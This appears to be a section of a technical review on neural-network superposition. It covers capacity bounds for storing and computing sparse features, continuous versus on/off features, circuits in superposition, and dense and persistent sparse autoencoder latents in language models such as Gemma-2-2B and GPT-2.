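A second version of the theorem covers the case with 50 active features. It assumes that each feature is either on or off and requires only that some threshold on each readout separate the two states. The lower bound is the same. The paper states this version for k below √n, but the step that uses Alon's theorem needs k²(4k + 1) < n, which allows k up to 62 for a million features. Neither version specifies the constant factor in the bound, so neither gives a specific minimum number of neurons for this layer.

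The threshold version shows that on/off values do not remove the k² from a worst-case guarantee. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't remove it either, since a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. This is consistent with the example of two features sharing one neuron, where a ReLU raised R² from 1/2 to nearly 1. The ReLU made the estimated values more accurate by turning −1 into 0, but it didn't help identify which feature was on, because a threshold on the raw activation already identified f_1 whenever at most one feature was on.

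The lower bound allows the readout weights v_i to differ greatly from the feature's direction w_i. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add one common vector to every feature direction and another common vector to every readout. If the added vectors are three times as long as the original ones, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each readout has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature. The readouts still work, at a width larger by only a constant factor, because only the overlap between one feature's readout and another feature's direction has to be small. Two nearly parallel feature directions in a trained network are therefore not enough to show that the features interfere. This freedom disappears as the lengths of both kinds of vector approach 1.

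### Readouts that search for a sparse explanation

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, gives a worst-case guarantee at a much smaller width. It replaces the linear readout with a search. Among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, the decoder chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable directions, a width of order

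k log(n/k)

is enough to recover every input with at most k active features exactly. At k = 50 and n = 1,000,000 this is about 500, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves out.

The 12 badly chosen features all have readouts close to 1, while the feature they disturb reads about 0.53. If a decoder subtracts the 12 directions from the activations, nothing remains and the false reading disappears. A linear readout cannot do this because it applies the same weights regardless of which other features are on. The k² growth therefore comes from requiring both a linear readout and a worst-case guarantee, and relaxing either requirement reduces it to k.

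Shi and colleagues explain that the usual guarantee for sparse recovery requires every small group of directions to behave almost like perpendicular vectors. Random directions satisfy this with high probability at the stated width. Pairwise separation is not enough. The three directions at 120 degrees in the earlier example are as far apart as possible, yet no decoder can tell "all on" from "all off".

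It is unclear whether this helps a real network. One further layer can only take weighted sums and apply its activation function, so Garg and colleagues' lower bound applies to what each of its neurons can detect alone. Several layers could in principle subtract known features step by step. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, by Vompa (2026), cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of most language models, can run a sparse-recovery algorithm of this type. The proof does not show that trained models do so.

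### Inputs chosen independently of the directions

Vompa's own theorem keeps the linear readout and relaxes the worst-case guarantee. The input comes first. Any k features may be active, with any values between −1 and 1, and these values may depend on one another in any way. The feature directions are then drawn uniformly at random, independently of the input, and each feature is read along its own direction. Without other noise, all n errors are below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

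m ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

As in the derivation above, the proof bounds the chance of an interference of ε or more in one readout by 2·exp(−mε²/2k), then sums this bound over all n readouts. If the activations also contain random noise, part of the allowed error must be reserved for it, and the noise in each neuron must shrink in proportion to 1/√(ln n).

For a million features with 50 active, ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 7,600 neurons, compared with 553,000 from the worst-case formula in the previous section. A layer with 10,000 neurons could store about 360 million features under the weaker guarantee, but the worst-case formula would not guarantee that it could store more features than neurons.

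The probability in this theorem is over random choices of directions, but a trained network has one fixed set of directions and receives many inputs. If each input fails with probability at most δ, the expected share of inputs that fail is also at most δ, whatever distribution the inputs come from. So with δ = 0.0001, at least 99 percent of random choices of directions fail on at most 1 percent of inputs.

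The same bound can cover a whole list of N inputs, as long as the list does not depend on the directions. Adding up the chances of failure replaces ln(2n/δ) with ln(2nN/δ). For the same n, k, ε and δ, this gives the following widths:

| Inputs that must all be read correctly | Sufficient width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,600 |
| 1 million | 13,200 |
| 10 trillion | 19,600 |
| Every set of 50 features (about 3 × 10²³⁵) | 225,000 |

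The required width depends only on the logarithm of the number of inputs, N, so covering even an enormous list of real texts adds little width. If the inputs include all sets of k features, however, ln N is roughly k ln(n/k), and multiplying this by the k already in the formula gives a factor of k². The two kinds of guarantee therefore set the ends of a range of widths, and a network that has to handle only some combinations of features can need a width much closer to the smaller end.

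Vompa tested the estimates on artificial data with 512 to 4,096 features, 64 to 512 dimensions and 2 to 24 active features. Each trial turned on a random set of features at strength 1, without noise. With 40,000 trials per setting, the failure rate approached the one predicted by a normal approximation as failures became rare. The comparison used only settings with at least 100 failures, or a failure rate of at least 0.25 percent, so the much smaller rates in the million-feature example come from the mathematics alone. The simulations also used only random directions, so they check the calculation but not whether it describes trained networks.

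In a separate experiment, Vompa looked for signs that real activations contain features that a single linear step misses. An ordinary TopK SAE computes one weighted sum per latent and keeps only the largest sums. Vompa compared it with two SAEs that refine their choice of latents over several steps. One uses matching pursuit, which repeatedly selects the best-fitting latent and subtracts its contribution. The other, IHT-SAE, adjusts all its estimates at each step and keeps only the largest. All three SAEs could use at most 32 latents per input.

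On CLIP, a model that connects images with text, matching pursuit raised the explained variance from 70 to 76 percent, and IHT-SAE with 16 steps did nearly as well. On the language model Qwen3-4B, every SAE explained about 99.9 percent of the variance, so Vompa also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its prediction error rose. It rose by 0.100 with the ordinary SAE, 0.041 with matching pursuit and 0.132 with 16 steps of IHT-SAE. Vompa suggests that matching pursuit does better on Qwen3-4B because a few very large values dominate the activations.

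These results are only weak evidence that a linear readout cannot recover some features. The multi-step SAEs do more computation per input, one of them made the language model worse, and the true features are unknown. Vompa calls the connection between the theorem and how language models work speculative, and acknowledges that nothing guarantees uniformly distributed directions in a real model.

### What the computation theorems guarantee

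The theorems on computing in superposition differ in the same way. Adler and Shavit's construction gives exact answers on every input in its range, but its basic version allows only two active features. Hänni and colleagues' Universal AND result holds for every input with at most k active features, where k is fixed. They note that k can grow as a power of log n if the width is larger by further logarithmic factors.

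Hänni and colleagues' weaker theorem on deep circuits covers all but a "negligible fraction" of the inputs on which the circuit stays sparse. They call a probability negligible if it falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows. This definition doesn't bound the probability at any particular n, such as n = 1,000,000.

The word "fraction" is a bigger problem if it means a share of all possible inputs, counted equally. There are about 3 × 10²³⁵ ways to choose a set of 50 features from a million. A network that failed on a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ fraction of these sets would still fail on more than 10¹³⁵ of them. Those failures could include every text ever written, because the features of a text depend on its language, subject and style, which makes real inputs far from a uniform sample of the possible sets.

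The appendix of the same paper avoids this problem by using a definition in which only the network's weights are random and the guarantee applies to each input separately. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the input, provided the choice does not depend on the weights. So for any distribution of sparse inputs that is independent of the weights, including the distribution of real text, most random choices of weights would fail on only a negligible share of inputs. Uneven inputs therefore do not invalidate this kind of possibility result.

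The guarantee does not cover weights that depend on the inputs, as trained weights do. Training may help by keeping features that often occur together from interfering, but errors on other combinations could then be larger than with random weights, and the theorem no longer limits them. The guarantee also fails if someone looks for an input that causes an error after examining the weights.

A lower bound, by contrast, is stronger if it also applies to networks that make mistakes. The nearly quadratic bound of Garg and colleagues applies only to networks that must read every sparse input correctly, and Vompa's theorem shows that much smaller widths can work on typical inputs. The nearly quadratic bound therefore places no comparable limit on a trained network that only has to do well on ordinary text.

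Adler and Shavit's lower bound holds even for networks that make mistakes on up to a fraction ε of the test inputs, for some ε below 1/2. Their proof treats each function as a codeword, the string of its outputs on the test inputs. If two functions differ on more than a fraction 2ε of these inputs, no single network can be right often enough for both, so they need different parameters. The proof then counts the functions in a large family in which every two differ by this much.

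Allowing errors lowers the bound only modestly. In one of the paper's tasks, the network has to rearrange on/off features into any specified order. For a million features, a network that makes no errors needs at least 18.5 million bits of parameters. If it may be wrong on 10 percent of the test inputs, the bound is still about 14.5 million bits.

The choice of test inputs matters more than the number of errors. The test set for ANDs weights every AND equally, so if most of the listed pairs are rare in real text, a network could be right on 99.9 percent of real inputs and wrong on most of the test set. The lower bound would then not apply to that network.

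## On/off features and continuous magnitudes

The theorems on computing in superposition assume that every feature is 0 or 1, but many properties come in degrees, such as how angry a text sounds or how far north a city lies. Networks can store such features about as easily as on/off ones. Computing with them is harder, because the theorems' constructions use the gap between "on" and "off" to remove errors between layers. Later work suggests that a network needs this gap only to determine whether a small circuit is in use. The values inside an active circuit can be continuous, but their errors build up from layer to layer.

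### Presence and value

An on/off feature is 0 or 1. A graded feature is 0 when inactive and can take any strength up to 1 when active. A signed feature can also be negative.

Signed features rule out some ways of fitting features into fewer neurons. In the earlier example, two on/off features share one neuron by pointing in opposite directions, so an activation of −1 means that f_2 is on. If f_1 could take the value −1, it would produce the same activation, so the neuron could represent f_1 alone but not both features.

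Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding from value-coding features. A feature is presence-coding if a linear classifier can detect whether a property holds, such as whether the current word is "cat". It is value-coding if a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, approximates a real number such as an angle or a coordinate. The definitions overlap, since 0 and 1 are also real numbers and a threshold can turn a graded feature into a yes-or-no answer. A city's latitude is a clearer case of value-coding because it has no "off" state.

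To show that networks learn value-coding features, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. For example, it had to predict that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network learned a vector for each city and passed the two vectors through one hidden layer. It was never given the cities' coordinates, but they are useful for this task because subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's gives the direction. A linear readout fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

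A second network learned modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock. It represented each number by sines and cosines, which trace out circles. In both tasks, each pair of inputs appeared only once across the training and test data, so the maps and circles could not have come from some pairs of cities or numbers appearing more often than others.

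Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the learned vectors to see which parts the networks used:

| Part of the vectors kept | Accuracy on cities | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions make up less than a tenth of the dimensions, yet preserve most of the accuracy. Without them, the city network does no better than guessing among four quadrants. The network must also use intermediate values, because two on/off numbers could divide the 1,000 cities into only four groups, too few for 93 percent accuracy.

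These experiments show that networks learn continuous features when a task requires arithmetic on them. Both tasks were chosen because they require it, so the results don't indicate how common continuous features are in a language model. The experiments also involve only a few values in a space with more than enough dimensions to hold them, and Prieto and colleagues point out that such maps and circles can exist without superposition.

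### Storing graded values

The storage bounds in the previous sections already allow any value between −1 and 1, so they apply unchanged to graded features. However, they limit only the absolute error ε. An error of 0.25 is harmless if the true value must be 0 or 1, but it makes a true value of 0.1 unreadable.

Interference also depends on the strength of the features that cause it. With random directions, the typical interference is

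√(Σ f_j² / m)

where the sum runs over the other active features. For on/off features this is the √(k/m) of the previous section. In the example with a million features, 10,000 neurons and 50 active features, it was about 0.07, and the largest false reading was about 0.35. If one of the 50 features has strength 10 and the rest have strength 1, the typical interference rises to 0.12 and the largest false reading to about 0.6. A threshold at 1/2 would then wrongly report about 20 inactive features as on.

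Weaker features cause less interference, but they are harder to detect. If the 50 active features have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical interference falls to 0.04 and the largest false reading to about 0.2. But about ten of the active features are weaker than 0.2, so any threshold low enough to include every active feature would also include some inactive ones.

Detecting graded features therefore requires a minimum strength, α. A threshold at α/2 separates active from inactive features if every error is below α/2. Vompa's formula for random inputs then gives a sufficient width proportional to 1/α². For a million features with 50 active and a failure probability of 1 percent, about 7,600 neurons are enough at α = 1. At α = 0.1, the formula gives about 765,000, which saves less than a quarter of the neurons compared with using one per feature.

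Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that a minimum strength is also necessary for a worst-case guarantee. As an active feature's strength approaches zero, its activations approach those of the inactive state, so the margin for a threshold shrinks to zero. They also show that, for a given minimum, the distribution of strengths between that minimum and 1 makes no difference.

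A graded combination of features is a weighted average of on/off combinations, so a linear readout that stays below its threshold on all the on/off combinations also stays below it on the graded ones. Letting the interfering features vary in strength therefore creates no new worst cases. The difficulty comes from the feature being detected, which may be weak while the interfering features are at full strength.

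### ANDs and rounding

The constructions for logical functions have more trouble with graded values. The neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) computes the AND of two on/off features, but there is no single correct AND of 0.6 and 0.6. The minimum and the product are two natural choices, and both agree with AND when the inputs are 0 or 1:

| x | y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
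| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The neuron gives the same output for two features at 0.6 as for one at full strength and one at 0.2.

A different neuron can compute the minimum, since min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y), but it is active whenever x is on and y is off. Universal AND can share neurons among many features because each neuron outputs zero unless at least two of its features are on, and the neuron for the minimum lacks this property.

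If all active features are stronger than 1/2, the original neuron can still detect whether both are present. One feature alone never exceeds 1, so the neuron outputs 0, while two features add up to more than 1. But with a minimum strength of 0.6, the output for a true AND can be as low as 0.2, so the tolerable error falls from 1/2 to 0.1. The width in Universal AND grows as 1/ε², so this requires about 25 times as many neurons.

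Weaker features would have to be rounded to 0 or 1 first. Two ReLUs are enough to build a rounding function:

r(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

This function returns 0 for any x up to 0.25 and 1 for any x of 0.75 or more. A feature that should be 0 but is 0.1 because of interference is reset to 0. So is a feature whose true value is 0.1, because the function receives the same number in both cases. Between 0.25 and 0.75 the function has a slope of 2, so it doubles any error instead of removing it.

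A better rounding function would not solve this problem. To remove small errors around a value, a function must be flat near that value. If every number between 0 and 1 is a possible value, the function must be flat over that whole range, so its output carries no information.

Rounding can still work if a feature has a limited number of levels. With 11 levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a staircase function removes any error below 0.05. This is a tenth of the error that on/off features tolerate, so if the required width scales as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, the network must be about 100 times as wide. On/off features are the coarsest case, and error correction requires more width as the network has to distinguish values more finely.

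Another way to keep the boolean model is to divide a continuous value into bins and treat each bin as a separate on/off feature. A city's latitude would become a set of features such as "between 40 and 41 degrees north", of which exactly one is on. This increases the number of features but not the number active at once, so it adds little to the width needed for storage. However, bins are a poor format for arithmetic, because comparing two latitudes with 25 bins each involves 625 pairs of bins, whereas one weighted sum can subtract two continuous values.

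### Thresholds and the gap between two capacity results

Thresholding may also help explain why the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues handle only about m^1.5 values at each step at width m, while Adler and Shavit's construction computes nearly m² features at the same width. Borobia and colleagues relate this difference to how each construction reads its features between stages.

Suppose each linear readout responds to its own feature with a strength of 1. Borobia and colleagues show that its squared response to another feature, averaged over all pairs, is at least

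(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is about 1/m when n is much larger than m, so a single active feature causes a typical error of at least 1/√m in the other readouts, however well the directions are arranged. Random directions come very close to this minimum.

In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, errors of this size add up in the next layer before that layer can round them, which limits n to about m^1.5. Adler and Shavit's network applies a threshold after each stage, which works as long as the interference stays within a margin. The threshold can turn a reading of 0.01 into exactly 0, so an inactive feature adds nothing to the next calculation.

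The two constructions also solve different tasks, so thresholding may not explain the whole gap. Each exponent describes what one particular construction achieves, and m^1.5 is not a proven limit for networks that work with approximate values. But if reaching the higher capacity required thresholding every value, continuous features could not benefit from it.

### Circuits with continuous values

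A series of posts by Lucius Bushnaq, Jake Mendel and Linda Linsefors suggests that they can. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* replaced logic gates with arbitrary small neural networks, called circuits. A single large network runs all of them in superposition, provided only a few are active on any input. Up to logarithmic factors, the large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the circuits together, where k is now the number of circuits active at once. The large network's number of weights, rather than its number of neurons, therefore limits how many circuits it can run.

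The original calculation underestimated how errors grow over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, by Linsefors and Bushnaq, corrected it with a new construction that embeds T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, in a network with m neurons per layer. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and reads its value by averaging the copies. Any two circuit neurons share at most one neuron of the large network, which limits how much one circuit can disturb another.

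Errors arise when the signals of active circuits leak into inactive circuits that share neurons with them. In the next layer, the leaked signal can return to the active circuits as noise. If nothing stopped it, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/m) per layer. This factor exceeds 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, so the noise would eventually overwhelm the signal.

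To prevent this, *Circuits in Superposition 2* assumes that a circuit ignores small inputs when it is inactive. A ReLU with a negative bias has this effect, because its output stays at 0 until the input is large enough. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. From the second layer onwards, the typical error of an active circuit in layer l is of order

√((l − 1) k T d² / m²)

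For all circuits to work on every allowed input, the number of circuits can be at most about

T ≈ m² / (k² d²)

again up to logarithmic factors. For circuits of fixed size, this is nearly quadratic in m, like Adler and Shavit's result, even though the active circuits may contain any continuous values. The network has to suppress noise only in circuits that are off. Errors in active circuits remain and accumulate, so the method works better for shallow circuits than for deep ones.

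This is an estimate, not a formal proof, and it relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated and that errors never grow large enough to switch on an inactive circuit. Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the construction in *Rotations in Superposition* on a network with hand-written weights and continuous inputs. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle once per layer.

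A plain rotation does not meet the condition for inactive circuits. Rotating a small error produces an error of the same size, so noise would pass straight through. They therefore gave each circuit an on/off indicator s and calculated each coordinate of the new vector as

ReLU(rotated coordinate + 2s − 1) − s

If s = 1, the ReLU receives the rotated coordinate plus 1. This is never negative for vectors of length at most 1, so subtracting s from the output gives the rotated coordinate exactly. If s = 0, the ReLU receives the coordinate minus 1, so anything smaller than 1 becomes 0. The rounding function r(x) from above removes errors from the indicator in every layer, but the vector's errors are never corrected. Each circuit combines one feature that encodes presence with two that encode values.

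The main test put 557 circuits of four neurons each into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Without sharing neurons, the circuits would have needed 2,228. The average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first four of five rotations when one circuit was active, and for the first three when two or three were active. The worst circuits failed sooner. All 557 did better than guessing the mean for two rotations with one circuit active, but for only one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

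The errors also grew faster than predicted. Once interference pushed an inactive circuit's indicator above 0.25, the rounding function no longer removed the interference. The circuit began to switch on, creating more noise that switched on further circuits. The authors call this a "seizure" and think it starts in the indicators of inactive circuits. The on/off part of the network therefore seems to have failed first and then worsened the errors in the continuous vectors.

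In a reply to a reader, the authors say that the construction works when T(d/m)² is below 0.004. With 1,000 neurons and d = 4, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit held for 10,000 neurons, the network could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. The authors acknowledge that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition in this regime. Their method is also general, and a design made specifically for rotations could do better.

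### Networks that learned to compute continuous functions

Hand-written weights can show that a solution exists, but not whether training finds it. A simple test is to train a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 continuous inputs, about two of which are active at a time. Borobia and colleagues recount that Braun and colleagues introduced this task in 2025, and that Bhagat and colleagues later disputed whether the trained network computed in superposition. Much of the network's apparent success came from a connection that bypassed the hidden neurons and mixed the inputs.

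Without that connection, a network trained on squared error computes 50 of the 100 functions almost perfectly and ignores the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it computes all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, but as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power. Sharing neurons, which causes many small errors, therefore gives a lower loss than ignoring some features, which causes large ones.

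In the shared solution, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons. Moving the activity that one feature produces onto another feature's neurons makes the network output the second feature instead. So the set of active neurons identifies the feature, and the strength of their activity gives its value. The outputs are about 0.81 times as large as they should be, because shrinking them also reduces the interference in inactive outputs. All features shrink by nearly the same factor, which preserves their relative sizes.

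Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks to study the effect of the error measure more systematically. For each network, they calculated how many features could be active before a linear readout with a threshold would fail on at least one feature in the worst case. The table gives typical results for networks with twice as many features as neurons:

| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth power | Random directions |
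|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 200 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 400 | 1 | 10 | 8 |

Networks trained on squared error cannot reliably detect every feature when as few as two are active. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error can do so with several active, but only one or two more than random directions allow. The calculation uses on/off inputs, while Borobia and colleagues caution that their toy networks were trained on continuous ones. The calculation therefore measures how well the learned directions could support on/off features, not how accurately the networks handle continuous values.

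These results also depend on an unusual training objective. Language models are trained to predict the next word rather than to minimise either of these two errors, and it is unclear which of the two solutions that training favours inside a layer.

### Evidence from language models

Language models contain some continuous features. Prieto and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that linear readouts can recover latitude, longitude and a notion of time from a language model's activations. This doesn't show whether the model uses the information, and the removal experiments on cities and modular addition answer that question only for small networks.

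Some on/off indicators also seem to control other computations. In the discussion of *Rotations in Superposition*, a reader pointed to research by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features for whether a model recognises a person or thing. These features help determine whether the model tries to recall facts about it. Similarly, in the rotation circuits, an indicator controls whether a more complicated calculation runs.

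Supporters of the boolean picture have suggested that circuits for recognising pairs of words probably work in an on/off way, and so do induction heads. An induction head is a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. A reviewer of early work on Universal AND disagreed, guessing that most computations are closer to continuous than to boolean. The reviewer had the impression that neither kind of circuit occurs cleanly in language models. Induction heads, for example, do many other things, and even when they continue a repeated pattern, they seem to depend on meaning as well as exact matches.

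This is an informed guess by a reviewer who had not examined either circuit in detail. But it identifies a weakness in the case for boolean features. Researchers can often describe a computation in on/off terms without showing that intermediate values make no difference to the network's computation.

One way to test for rounding is to change a model's activations slightly and measure the effect on later layers. If the model rounds a feature, small changes should have almost no effect until they cross a threshold. A graph of the effect against the size of the change would start with a flat stretch, called an activation plateau. If the model uses the exact value, the effect should grow steadily from the start.

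Borobia and colleagues cite experiments of this type by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who report evidence that large language models correct errors in specific features. This supports the idea that models suppress some interference, but it does not imply that all their features are on/off. The circuits described above also suppress small errors when inactive, and they preserve continuous values when active. To distinguish on/off features from continuous ones, an experiment has to change an active feature along its own direction. A plateau there would suggest rounding, whereas a plateau for changes in random directions could come from inactive circuits alone.

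Neurons also don't have to be silent for a network to suppress noise. The construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2* leaves most neurons at zero, whereas about 20 percent of the neurons in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 are active at a time. The paper explains that two active neurons can cancel each other's response to small changes, as they do in the upper flat part of r(x). The share of active neurons is therefore weak evidence about whether a network suppresses noise.

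The values of sparse autoencoder latents are also hard to interpret. A latent with a wide range of positive values may correspond to a graded feature, but interference and reconstruction errors can also spread out the values of an on/off feature. The value may also reflect the model's confidence. After one ambiguous word, a model might represent "the text is in French" at half strength, even though the text either is or isn't in French. A more direct test would replace each active latent's value with its average and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Much worse predictions would show that later layers use the differences in value, whatever those differences mean.

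## Features that are active most of the time

Superposition works because most features are zero at any one time, but some properties of text are almost always present. Every word has a position in its sentence, for example, and a model that predicts the next word can nearly always use that information. If a layer holds many features like this, k is larger than the theory assumes, and the layer needs to be wider.

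### Density across tokens and across documents

Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own activations. The density of a feature is the share of tokens on which it is active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

Density is an average over all text, so features with the same density can behave very differently. If 2 percent of documents are in French and a certain word ending occurs on every fiftieth token, both features have a density of 2 percent, but the French feature is on at every token of a French document and off everywhere else. Features for language, topic and whether a text is computer code are all context-wide, meaning they are rare across documents but constant within one. Position in a sentence, by contrast, is dense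 in every document. Density also depends on the data, since "the text is code" has a density of 100 percent in a collection that contains only code.

On/off features are hardest to represent in superposition when they are on about half the time. A feature that is on 95 percent of the time equals 1 minus a feature that is on 5 percent of the time. The 1 adds the same vector to the activations on every input, so each readout can subtract its effect as a constant, and what remains is sparse. This does not work for a graded feature, because its value varies while it is on.

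### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually learn some dense latents even though training discourages latents from activating. To test whether the training itself creates these dense latents, Sun and colleagues took an SAE trained on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and identified the subspace spanned by the directions of its dense latents. They then set the part of the activations inside this subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on the rest.

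The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, but they came back when the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents was removed instead. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not reduce it.

According to the paper, 21 latents of one type make up 20 percent of the dense latents in the last layer, which implies a total of about 105 out of 16,384. A similar calculation for another type gives about 120. Most other layers have fewer, because the number rises in the last two layers.

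The experiment shows that the density comes from particular directions in the activations rather than an artifact of training, but not that each dense latent corresponds to one dense feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some latents are noisy sums of many sparse features. Others may mix several dense features, because an SAE gains little by separating features that are nearly always on together.

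### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction, which researchers first took for a defect. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined the densest latents in many SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same few. One was more active later in the text (on for about 40 percent of tokens), and another was more active near the beginning (about 35 percent). A third responded to the very first token (30 percent), and a fourth to repetitive sequences such as lists of dates (20 percent). The last two always seemed to have an opposite latent, which was less dense and which people could not interpret. Gao and colleagues conjectured that the optimisation had failed, and that the opposite latent cancelled false activity in the original one.

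Sun and colleagues measured how common these pairs of opposite latents are. For each latent, they looked for another whose encoder weights and decoder direction were both nearly opposite, and scored the match from the two cosine similarities. Most latents that were active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9 out of 1. The trend also appeared in GPT-2 and in two types of SAE. They concluded that each pair represents a single line. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a line, one for each direction.

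*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that the best SAE for a single variable x needs at most two latents, even if x has a cluster of extreme values. When the penalty on activity is small, the SAE reconstructs x almost exactly, and the activity it needs is the distance |x − b|, where b is the constant in its reconstruction. The average distance is smallest when b is the median of x. If x is at its lowest value more than half the time, that value is the median and all other values lie above it, so one latent is enough. Otherwise, x takes values on both sides of the median, and the best SAE uses two opposite latents.

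The proof also explains why dense latents are rarely active on more than half of all tokens, since at most half of the values can lie on one side of a median. Dorrell adds, crediting Sun and colleagues, that the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can be negative. Opposite pairs are therefore not evidence of failed optimisation, although poor training could still have produced some of the pairs in GPT-2, because the proof only covers ideal SAEs. If most of the 105 or so dense latents in Gemma's last layer belong to pairs, they represent little more than 50 variables.

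### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma-2-2B into six types:

| Type | What the latents track | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, whole text in all layers |
| Context-binding | Which of the text's main ideas is current | Middle layers |
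| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of the next token | Mainly the last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | One pair in most layers |

Some of these features have a clear function. The alphabet latent for R is active on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Among the nullspace latents, one pair closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair's direction changed that uncertainty far more than removing a random latent's direction. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the step that rescales the activations, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence.

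Besides the sparsity assumption, context-binding latents challenge the sparse boolean model's assumption that each direction always stands for the same property, because their meaning may change from text to text. In one text, a pair of these latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the activations along each direction while the model continued a text, and a second model judged which of the two ideas the continuation resembled. For several pairs, the push usually moved the continuation towards the right idea. Given examples from other texts, the second model classified 53 to 80 percent of cases as unclear, compared with 2 to 5 percent when the examples came from the same text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might instead have a fixed but very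 abstract meaning that nobody has identified.

The six types cover less than half of the dense latents, so the function of most of them is unknown.

### Features that persist through a text

Context-wide features may be far more numerous than dense ones, because there are many possible topics. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in ordinary SAEs, which process each token separately and are not designed to favor persistent features. After a latent fired, they measured how much the activations still pointed in its direction some tokens later, compared with the average for all tokens. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this signal faded more slowly in real documents than in texts assembled from sentences of different documents. Sentences were intact in both, so the difference came from continuity between sentences. Single features may stay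 on, but related features with overlapping directions could also produce the signal by firing one after another.

Luo and colleagues then built an SAE that gives each latent a memory. If z_t is the latent's new activity at token t, the decoder uses

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) z_t

where the SAE learns a separate λ for each latent. At λ = 0.9, half of the memory is gone after about 7 tokens. At 0.999, the highest value allowed, this takes about 690. Most latents learned to forget quickly, and a small group kept information for much longer. The slowest 1 percent, about 160 latents, were enough for a linear readout to identify the current subject in a series of exam questions. They did this nearly as well as latents selected with the help of subject labels.

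Other designs fix in advance which part of the SAE should persist across tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves some latents for high-level features and trains them to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. Luo and colleagues also describe a method by Lubana and colleagues that predicts part of the activations from earlier tokens and encodes only the rest sparsely. The predicted part is dense, so in this picture sparsity applies mainly to new information.

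However, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual latents often fire at scattered positions in a text rather than steadily on neighbouring tokens. The two findings are compatible. The slower latents of Luo and colleagues fire more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, and only their memory lasts between those tokens. A model could likewise record the topic at a few positions and look it up when needed. Fewer context-wide features would then be active on each token than apply to the text.

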